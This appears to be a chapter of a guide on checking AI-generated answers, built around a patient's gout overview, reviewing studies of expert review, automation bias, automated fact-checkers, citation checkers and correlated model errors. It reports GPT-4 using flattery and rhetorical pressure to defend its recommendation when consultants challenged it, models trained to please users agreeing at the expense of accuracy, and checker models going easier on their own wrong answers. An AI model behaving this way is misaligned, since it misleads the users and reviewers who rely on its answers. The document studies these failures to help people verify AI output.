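Asking a second model is quick, and it may not make the same mistakes as the first. Anyone who had asked two of the three chatbots what PGGB stands for would have known that something was wrong. But different models learn from much of the same text and can make the same error. For example, many of them recommend walking to the car wash. If both models search the web, they may also repeat the same unreliable page.

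In the MIT Sloan School of Management article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh recommends that companies run separate "judge agents" to criticize other models' output. The advice is sensible, but the research in the article did not test it.

The best evidence for using a second model comes from a study by Palod and colleagues, in which one group saw arguments for and against each answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, and DeepSeek-V3, a different model from the same company, wrote the arguments. This group accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answer, and also accepted more of the right ones. The experiment was small, but the method takes very little effort to copy.

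The patient could paste in one claim and write, "Give the strongest case that this is right and the strongest case that it is wrong, with a source for each." A model asked for only one side may argue against a correct claim or defend a false one. Asking for both at least shows the patient what the disagreement would be about and gives them two sources to check.

### Arguing with the model

It is natural to ask "Are you sure?" when an answer seems doubtful. "GenAI as a Power Persuader", a paper by researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, examines what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did this. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports that the researchers recorded 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output.

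When the consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it usually defended it, at first with more statistics and information in favour of its original conclusion. If they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. Such an apology can easily be mistaken for a correction. When they still objected, it combined several kinds of argument, presenting itself as a careful analyst, adding calculations and using "we" as if the exchange were a partnership.

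Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in the *Harvard Business Review* article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The smaller figure may cover only those who challenged the model. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it did not, some of what the researchers called persuasion could have been a reasonable defence of the model's answer. The recorded conversations show how the model replied, but not how often its replies led someone to accept a wrong answer.

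Many users never argue with the model at all. Boston Consulting Group's research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, describes a GPT-4 experiment on which several of the same academics advised. Consultants who used the model for business problem solving did 23% worse than those who worked without it, and even participants the researchers had warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output.

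A model can also give in wrongly when a user objects. Palod and colleagues cite research in which training a model to satisfy users made it more likely to agree with them at the expense of accuracy. If the patient objects to the two-week interval and the model changes it to four, the new answer may be a real correction or just agreement with the patient. The patient cannot tell which from the reply, so neither holding firm nor backing down is good evidence of which interval is right.

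A challenge is more useful if it asks for something the patient can check elsewhere. "Give me the page and the exact sentence in the guideline that sets the interval" is better than "Are you sure?" because the patient can open the guideline and look for the sentence. If it is not on that page, further argument is pointless. Walsh likewise recommends checking facts outside the chat and asking the model for neutral answers.

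### What these checks cannot reach

All these checks start from something in the answer, so they are bad at finding what is missing. Comparing the overview with the guideline's table of contents may reveal a missing topic, but not a consideration that specialists take for granted and nobody has written down.

An answer can also draw a false conclusion from true claims. Suppose one guideline recommends a drug for most patients, and another advises against it for patients with heart disease. A model's overview reports both correctly but concludes that experts disagree about the drug, when the guidelines are compatible because they are about different patients. To see this, the reader has to know which differences between patients matter, which no single sentence in either guideline states.

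Outdated advice is hard to detect because the old source is real and supports the claim. The patient should always check the society's website for a newer edition. But specialists sometimes change their practice after a new trial, years before a society revises its guideline. Older pages then outnumber newer ones, so repeating the question, asking another model and searching the web may all return advice that specialists have dropped.

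### When to stop and ask an expert

More checking is worthwhile as long as a document could settle the question, such as whether the guideline has two weeks or four. Another hour of searching is unlikely to help if the patient has found the right page and still can't tell what it means for them, or if two good sources disagree and the patient can't work out why.

The patient should also stop early if the first few checks turn up serious errors. Errors tend to cluster, so an overview with three bad citations out of the first five is probably not worth repairing. Reading a health service's page on gout instead would be quicker.

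Some questions should go to a professional even if every check has gone well. The patient should not start, stop or change the dose of a drug because an overview passed these checks, since it could have left out their own kidney function or another medicine they take. The checking is still useful because it lets them ask a precise question. A doctor can answer "The guideline is to raise the dose every four weeks, but does that apply to me with weak kidneys?" much faster than they can look over 60 claims.

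## How well experts check AI answers, and how long it takes

A rheumatologist will catch errors in the gout overview that a patient cannot, but specialists miss errors even in their own field. The most detailed evidence comes from deep research reports, which an AI agent writes after searching the web in many steps, and which are long and cite their sources. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and one hard claim can take hours to check.

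### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in their field. The students earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Huang and colleagues preferred current students because senior researchers in a pilot often had a weaker grasp of fine details.

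Each expert wrote six research questions on topics they had published on or knew well. Three AI systems wrote reports on the questions, and the expert picked one report per system, choosing those they felt most confident about checking. The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favoring those that were central to the report or that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful. Each claim was a complete sentence and counted as unsupported if any part of it lacked support.

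The test set also included 143 hidden claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues made 120 of them false by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, crediting a finding to the wrong source or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were true, narrow claims with supporting citations. Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence in their verdicts.

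### How to read the 60.8%

Most of the hidden claims were false, so an expert would have scored 84% by rejecting all of them and 16% by accepting all of them. It is therefore misleading to compare the figure with the 50% expected from a coin toss, which it only slightly exceeds.

The experts accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 falsified claims, or 28% to 47%. They made 56 mistakes in total, and at most 23 of those can be true claims that they wrongly rejected, so at least 33 were falsified claims that they accepted. The upper figure applies if they never rejected a true claim.

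It would be wrong to quote 60.8% as the accuracy of expert review in general, because overall accuracy would be higher on ordinary reports, which contain fewer false claims. Leaving out the falsified claims, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. On a set with that share, an expert who missed 47% of unsupported claims and never rejected a true one would score 87%. The share in whole reports is probably lower than 27%, because the researchers favored doubtful claims.

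The hidden answers seem sound. About a month after the last round, Huang and colleagues showed the experts the hidden claims and how the claims were made, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts. People may agree more readily once they have seen the answer, but this suggests that most of the mistakes were oversights rather than disputes about the facts.

Fifteen reports at three per expert means only five experts, so one careless person could noticeably change the result. Time and fatigue probably mattered too, since annotators in the pilot concentrated well on the first few claims and then got worse. Specialists in one area of language model research were also slower and made more errors when the report covered even a neighbouring area.

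Checking a gout overview against a guideline is in some ways easier than checking a research claim, because the dosing table is in one document, while the evidence for a research claim may be spread over many papers. But a rheumatologist at work has no hidden test to pass, or pay that depends on passing it.

### Judging an agent's evidence

The same experts did much better when they could judge an AI agent's verdict and reasons. In each of three further rounds, an agent checked the claims, and the expert reviewed the ones where the agent disagreed with the current verdict. The expert changed the verdict only if the agent had stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues warned the experts that the agents' verdicts and their own earlier ones contained mistakes, but did not tell them how good each agent was.

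Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first of these rounds, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third, in which the agent ran on GPT-5. The changes in the first round were as follows:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after seeing the agent's case | Share of hidden claims | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
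| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

A wrong agent misled a correct expert on four of the hidden claims, or 2.8%. This could only happen on the 23 claims where the expert was right and the agent was wrong, so the experts gave way on 17% of the claims where they could have been misled. Where the expert was wrong and the agent was right, the expert accepted the correction on 32 of 40 claims. The agent alone was right on 73% of the hidden claims, and the expert and agent together did better than either alone.

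None of the 16 claims that both had got wrong improved. This is a weakness of the method, because experts review disagreements and may never see an error that both made.

Some of the gain may come from the experts rechecking the same claims in every round. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked its work without an agent. They calculated that reviewing a random three quarters of the disagreements would have brought accuracy to 89.5% after three rounds, close to the full result, but reviewing a random quarter would have brought it to only 76.2%.

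### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Evidence can also persuade people of something false. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and they were free to change their own answers.

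With CORA's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

These groups are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so those already inclined to switch may have rated them more generously. Still, the result suggests a risk in checking an overview by reading its citations. A rheumatologist who remembers a four-week interval and then sees a real guideline cited for a two-week interval may doubt their memory before the citation.

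### Minutes per claim

Building the DeepFact benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims in 20 reports, or about 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds. On the 621 claims in the test set, the first round used 65.5% of the experts' time. If those claims took as long on average as the rest, the rounds compare like this:

| Round | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time | Minutes per claim |
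|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 621 | 65.5% | 17 |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 9 |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 5 |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 5 |

The experts were faster when judging an agent's case than when starting from scratch, partly because by the later rounds they already knew the reports and much of the evidence.

The HalluHard figure of five minutes per claim is lower, and may still be too high. It assumes that each of the two postgraduates spent ten hours, but Fan and colleagues report "around 10 hours for both annotators", which could be their combined total. If so, a claim took one person two and a half minutes, and checking the gout patient's 20 cited claims would take 50 minutes.

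DeepFact's 17 minutes covers a whole sentence, while HalluHard counts atomic claims. If a sentence contains three atomic claims, 17 minutes comes to between five and six minutes per claim. At these rates, checking the overview with 60 atomic claims would take between two and a half and five and a half hours. A specialist who knows the guidelines well could be faster, and one who has to search for an obscure trial could be much slower.

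Reviewing is far quicker when the reader doesn't have to look anything up. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with errors planted in 200 radiology reports, such as omissions or mixing up left and right. The fastest human reader took 25 seconds per report. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and the other radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%.

Clinicians also have an advantage when checking notes of their own consultations, because they were in the room. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts such notes, reports that editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot than wrong statements.

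### Doctors who edit AI drafts

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied nine eye surgeons in India who answered common questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit GPT-4o's drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144 and spent an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds when they wrote the answers themselves.

The surgeons caught some serious errors. One draft denied that the operation involves putting a needle in the eye, and another told patients to fast for six hours when two would be enough. But the surgeons also left in some advice they disagreed with. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week, and a surgeon who would have said two weeks left it alone because it was "not completely wrong". An expert could let a wrong dosing interval in the gout overview through in the same way.

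Even so, the drafts seem to have helped. Other surgeons in the study, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated 14 of the handwritten answers as harmful, compared with seven of those that started from an editable draft. Sharma and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so the study cannot show what share of errors the surgeons missed.

Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* summarizes a study with 100 simulated cancer patients. GPT-4's drafts were safe to send unedited in 58% of cases, and 7.7% would have put the patient at risk. Doctors' replies based on the drafts differed in content from those they wrote unaided, which suggests that the drafts shaped their advice. The model's errors tended to come from misjudging urgency rather than from wrong medical facts, and checking each factual claim would not reveal such misjudgments.

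One reviewer can also miss an invented detail that another catches. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. One draft is not enough to estimate an error rate.

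### Mathematicians reviewing AI proofs

Reviewing proofs takes many people, even though mathematics should be easier to check than medicine because a proof is either valid or not. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees per proof, for a total of between 78 and 117 reviews. The referees also judged originality, clarity and citations, and they could ask for revisions to a flawed proof without rejecting it.

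With open problems, reviewers also have to find out whether the result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures labelled "open" in a database of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and human experts then evaluated its findings. The project reported 13 successes. Some were solutions that already existed in the literature, and no one had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open, so 13 out of 700 is not the rate at which the AI proved open conjectures.

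The largest set of recent reviews covers ten results that OpenAI announced on August 1, 2026. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any main result. The reviews varied in depth and covered some of the supporting results only in part. Unlike DeepFact, they didn't use planted errors, so they can't measure how many mistakes the mathematicians would have missed.

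### Automation bias

People tend to check less carefully when a machine has already given an answer, which psychologists call automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion. A rheumatologist makes an omission error by not thinking of a warning about weak kidneys that the overview left out, and a commission error by adopting the two-week interval.

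Laziness only partly explains this bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. *Black Box Warning* cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

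Wrong AI suggestions can make experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers designed the experiment to win the radiologists' trust and then mislead them, so the size of the drop cannot be applied to everyday work.

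Errors in AI answers can also mislead doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered suggestions.

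ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Every group had access to ChatGPT and had taken the training course, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the course helped.

Even when experts rarely change their minds, AI advice can make more of their correct judgements wrong than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 cases and correcting a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

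The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favorable view of AI also corrected fewer. In the gout overview, replacing a wrong dose takes a few seconds once the guideline is open, but finding the guideline takes longer, and a busy reviewer is likely to skip that step.

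*Check the box!* reports that automation bias in flight simulators fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. People also did better when they were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system. Adding a second crew member made no difference.

It may also help to look at the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that presents them in that order. Some of the six researchers who tried it traced discrepancies to the underlying data, but they could not check information missing from both the data and their own knowledge. The rheumatologist could do something similar by writing down the dose and interval from the guideline before reading the overview. Writing down an answer from memory gives less protection, since the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues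 did this and still abandoned some correct answers.

### Missed errors when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when there are few to find. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated this in visual search experiments, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible.

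If those rates applied to written claims, a reader checking an overview with 60 claims, half of them wrong, would miss 7% of the 30 errors, or about two. If a model got only 1% of its claims wrong, 100 such overviews would contain 60 errors, and readers would miss 30% of them, or 18. The more accurate model would still leave far fewer errors per overview, but checking would remove only 70% of its errors, compared with 93% for the less accurate model.

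Adding reviewers does not always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer catches an error with probability p, the chance that at least two out of three catch it is:

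> p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers miss errors independently, a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer whenever p, the single reviewer's chance of catching an error, is below one half. At p = 48.9%, the majority catches 48.4%. Rechecking any claim that at least one of the three doubts would catch 87%. In practice, reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle errors, so the gain would be smaller, and more claims that are correct would be rechecked.

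About 41% of the claims in the DeepFact test were either falsified or naturally unsupported. The experts might miss a larger share of the errors in an overview where only 5% of the claims are wrong, because people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare. The experiments that showed this used images, however, so the size of the effect for text is uncertain.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues. Making people respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

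Epping and colleagues had some success with a similar method on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In the actual task, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Labellers missed fewer of these when half of the practice images, which came with feedback, showed cancerous cells. Asking labellers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

A hospital department that reviews many AI overviews could plant a few false claims in each one and tell the reviewers afterwards which they had missed. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted claims and remove them all before a doctor used the overview.

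## What automated checkers can and cannot take over

Unlike the annotators in the DeepFact pilot, an automated checker does not lose concentration after the first few claims, and it can check a whole overview for a few dollars. But most checkers run on a language model, so they can misread a source, miss a false claim or reject a true one, and a person still has to review what they flag.

### From search snippets to whole documents

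Most checkers, like HalluHard's judge, split an answer into atomic claims, search for evidence on each one and assess whether the evidence supports it. The simpler tools read only the snippets on the search results page. SAFE can run several Google searches per claim, while VeriScore searches only once and skips unverifiable statements. After each search, FIRE either gives a verdict or searches again.

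A snippet may leave out the table that gives the dosing interval in the Ruritanian guideline. A cautious checker would then mark both the incorrect "every two weeks" and the correct "every four weeks" as unsupported.

DeepFact-Eval, an agent that Huang and colleagues built for research reports, reads the entire report so that it knows what each claim refers to. It then writes up to five search queries, retrieves documents and has a cheaper model summarize them. It asks follow-up questions about each document to find details that the summary left out, such as the interval in the table. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can do a second round before it gives a verdict with reasons. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes another agent, which also checks statements without citations (40 of the overview's 60 claims) and can answer "Unknown" as well as "Right" or "Wrong".

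### Accuracy on expert-level claims

Huang and colleagues compared checkers on the 621 DeepFact test claims, scoring them against an answer key that specialists had corrected by auditing agents' verdicts. All the checkers except the one in the last row ran on GPT-4.1. The share of unsupported claims caught is approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
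|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | 77% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 49% | 61% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 80% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | 76% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 80% | Not reported |

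About 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate than using any of the four snippet-based checkers. SAFE caught slightly more of the unsupported claims than DeepFact-Eval with the same model, but only because it rejected most claims, whether or not they were supported. The comparison is a little unfair to the snippet-based checkers because they judge atomic claims, while DeepFact labels whole sentences, and a sentence fails if any part of it does. If its errors are independent, a checker that wrongly rejects 25% of true atomic claims will reject 58% of true sentences that contain three such claims.

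GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues turned into a checker, has the opposite fault. It tends to accept a claim if it finds sources on the same topic, so it accepted more than three quarters of the unsupported claims. Giving it a larger search budget raised the cost to $0.28 per claim without improving accuracy.

Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost by about 80% and lowers accuracy by only seven points. But it also reduces the share of unsupported claims caught from about 76% to 56%, a large loss for someone trying to find errors.

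DeepFact-Eval may also have had an advantage, because its verdicts prompted some of the corrections to the answer key. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, it matched 84.6% of the labels. Experts then reviewed the disagreements and often agreed with the checker, which raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. For example, SciFact marks "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, but the evidence it cites covers only common variants of that gene, and a rare variant seems to raise the risk. Like the DeepFact audits, this review would have missed errors that the checker and the labels shared.

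None of these percentages applies directly to a gout overview. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows how much a score depends on the benchmark's design. In its example, the same detector output scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or sentences.

### Finding the evidence and still getting it wrong

A checker can have the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a system built on a small open model. After they made the evidence easy to find, a single search found all of it for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate searches used two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain.

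The system nevertheless answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, which the software's validation rules then overturned. For example, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The software found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

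When the same system had to search full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and extra search steps did not recover the loss. Finding evidence therefore matters, but more searching does not necessarily make a checker better. In the DeepFact comparison, too, the gain came from an agent that examined its documents through detailed questions, while a bigger search budget did not improve GPT-Researcher.

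### The price of checking 60 claims

Huang and colleagues calculated the cost of checking whole sentences with DeepFact-Eval, using OpenAI's rates from December 2025. If the gout overview has 20 sentences containing its 60 atomic claims, checking it would cost $23.20 one sentence at a time, or $4.20 in groups of ten. Checking the atomic claims instead would cost $69.60 one claim at a time, or $12.60 in groups of ten.

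Suppose that three of the 60 claims (5%) are wrong and that the error rates in the table also hold for atomic claims. DeepFact-Eval would catch about two of the three errors and wrongly reject about seven of the 57 correct claims, so the rheumatologist would have about nine claims to recheck. SAFE would also catch about two errors, but it would wrongly reject about 34 correct claims, so the rheumatologist would have to recheck more than half of the overview.

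### Checking whether citations are real

Software can more easily check whether a cited work exists, because it can compare the reference with bibliographic databases. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 references, some real and some false. The false ones range from references to entirely invented papers to references with a single word changed, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need". *HALLMARK* does not test whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

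The language models in this table answered from memory unless the row says otherwise.

| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Estimated cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the publication's identifier (DOI) | 22% | 4% | None |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based tool | 82% | 5% | Close to none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | At least $3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | $3.00 |
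| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | $5.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | $0.25 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | Not reported |

Database access helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references, but it still flagged nearly half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although no database is complete. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger isolated this effect with a simple program that searched three databases for each title. When the program flagged every title missing from at least one database, it wrongly flagged 73% of real references. Requiring the title to be missing from all three cut this to 5%, but the program then caught just 25% of the false references, because a title search still finds a match when a false reference has a real title but the wrong authors or journal.

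The combination in the last row avoids both problems. The rule-based tool compares each reference's title, authors, venue and year with the records it finds. It settled all but 237 of the 1,119 references this way and passed the rest to the language model.

The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its scores and those of the combination as an upper limit. It also did well on 341 references across 42 subjects that ChatGPT had produced in other researchers' work, catching 93% of the false ones and wrongly flagging 8% of the real ones. It caught only a quarter of the references that listed the wrong authors for a real paper, though there were just 12 of these.

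Models that check references from memory can raise more false alarms on recent papers. On real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose to 76%, because it tended to flag whatever it did not recognize. Two Claude models with more recent training data stayed at 7% and 12%. If a rheumatologist asks a model to check references from memory, it is therefore likely to wrongly flag the newest guidelines and trials, which are often the most important.

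### How many flags are right

A checker that catches 90% of fabricated citations and flags only 5% of real ones sounds reliable. How far to trust one of its flags depends on the base rate, which is the share of citations that are fabricated in the first place:

> share of flags that are right = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

For 1,000 citations, this checker gives:

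| | 2% fabricated | 30% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 20 | 300 |
| Fabricated and flagged | 18 | 270 |
| Real but flagged | 49 | 35 |
| All flags | 67 | 305 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 89% |
| Fabricated citations among the unflagged | 2 of 933 | 30 of 695 |

When 2% of citations are fabricated, nearly three flags in four are false alarms. Reviewers should therefore look up the source before concluding that a flagged citation is fabricated, especially if an author's reputation is at stake. The checker is still very useful, because it reduces the number of citations to review from 1,000 to 67 and misses only two fabrications. It may also make reviewers more alert, since people miss fewer errors when errors are common, and 27% of the flagged citations are fabricated.

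At 30%, the reviewer can presume that a flagged citation is bad and ask the writer to provide the source. The main risk is now in the unflagged citations, about one in 23 of which is fabricated. A reviewer who checks only the flagged citations will miss 30 fabrications.

The real checkers in HALLMARK do worse when 2% of references are false, a rate that Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider realistic for conference papers. About 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right, 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 4% of GPT-5.1's. Gemini misses half of the false references, but its flags are right more often than Sonnet's because it raises far fewer false alarms. ICLR, a machine learning conference, ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant false-positive rate. The conference rejected papers only after confirming that their references were false.

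In chatbot answers to HalluHard's research questions, up to 7% of the cited claims had a wrong or invented reference, even with web search. At that rate, about 58% of the example checker's flags would be correct. A flagged citation is therefore more likely to be wrong in the gout overview than in a careful researcher's paper.

### Writing is cheaper than checking

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of checking AI-written misinformation. They had seven models write false or misleading articles on 60 topics, then gave the articles to a fact-checking agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and searched the web. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much.

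The ratio of checking cost to writing cost passed 100 only for the two cheapest models, Qwen3.5-Flash (147) and Grok-4.1-Fast (169). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive, it was 3.6. Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written it, and web searches accounted for about two thirds of that. The highest ratios therefore come mainly from the low cost of writing with some models.

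Ordinary answers are easier to check than these articles, which the models wrote to mislead, often placing invented experts at real institutions. But an invented source in an ordinary answer, such as the trial by Harlan and Weiss, would be about as hard to check. An answer from an agent that searches the web also costs more to write, which lowers the ratio.

The imbalance between writing and checking does carry over, because retrieving and reading evidence costs money whatever the writer's intentions. At GPT-4.1's prices, 60 claims in about 500 words cost less than a cent to write, while even the lowest DeepFact-Eval estimate, $4.20, is several hundred times that. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that checking could also make ordinary tasks such as coding many times more expensive. More expensive checks were not always more accurate, and extra checking sometimes made the results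 worse.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker is least useful when it makes the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so using one of the best models to check another does not guarantee an independent check.

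An automated checker makes weak answers look better than they are when it makes the same mistakes. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and a higher one among the most accurate. For n equally correlated judges, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise:

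> n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. A rheumatologist who sees ten models agree on a two-week interval therefore has much less evidence than ten independent opinions would provide.

Models are also more lenient toward their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images, with no label showing which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was overall and how convincing each writer's errors were.

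Using a different model may therefore help, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the difference itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than Claude alone.

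Shared blind spots matter less when a checker looks up sources instead of relying on memory. If it opens the Ruritanian guideline and finds "every four weeks", it no longer matters that both models associate allopurinol with two weeks. *VeriHarness* (2026) makes this case even for a checker that is the same model as the writer, because the checker can concentrate on one claim and look up a source that the writer never opened. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested models without any sources, so their figures may overstate the problem for checkers that search.

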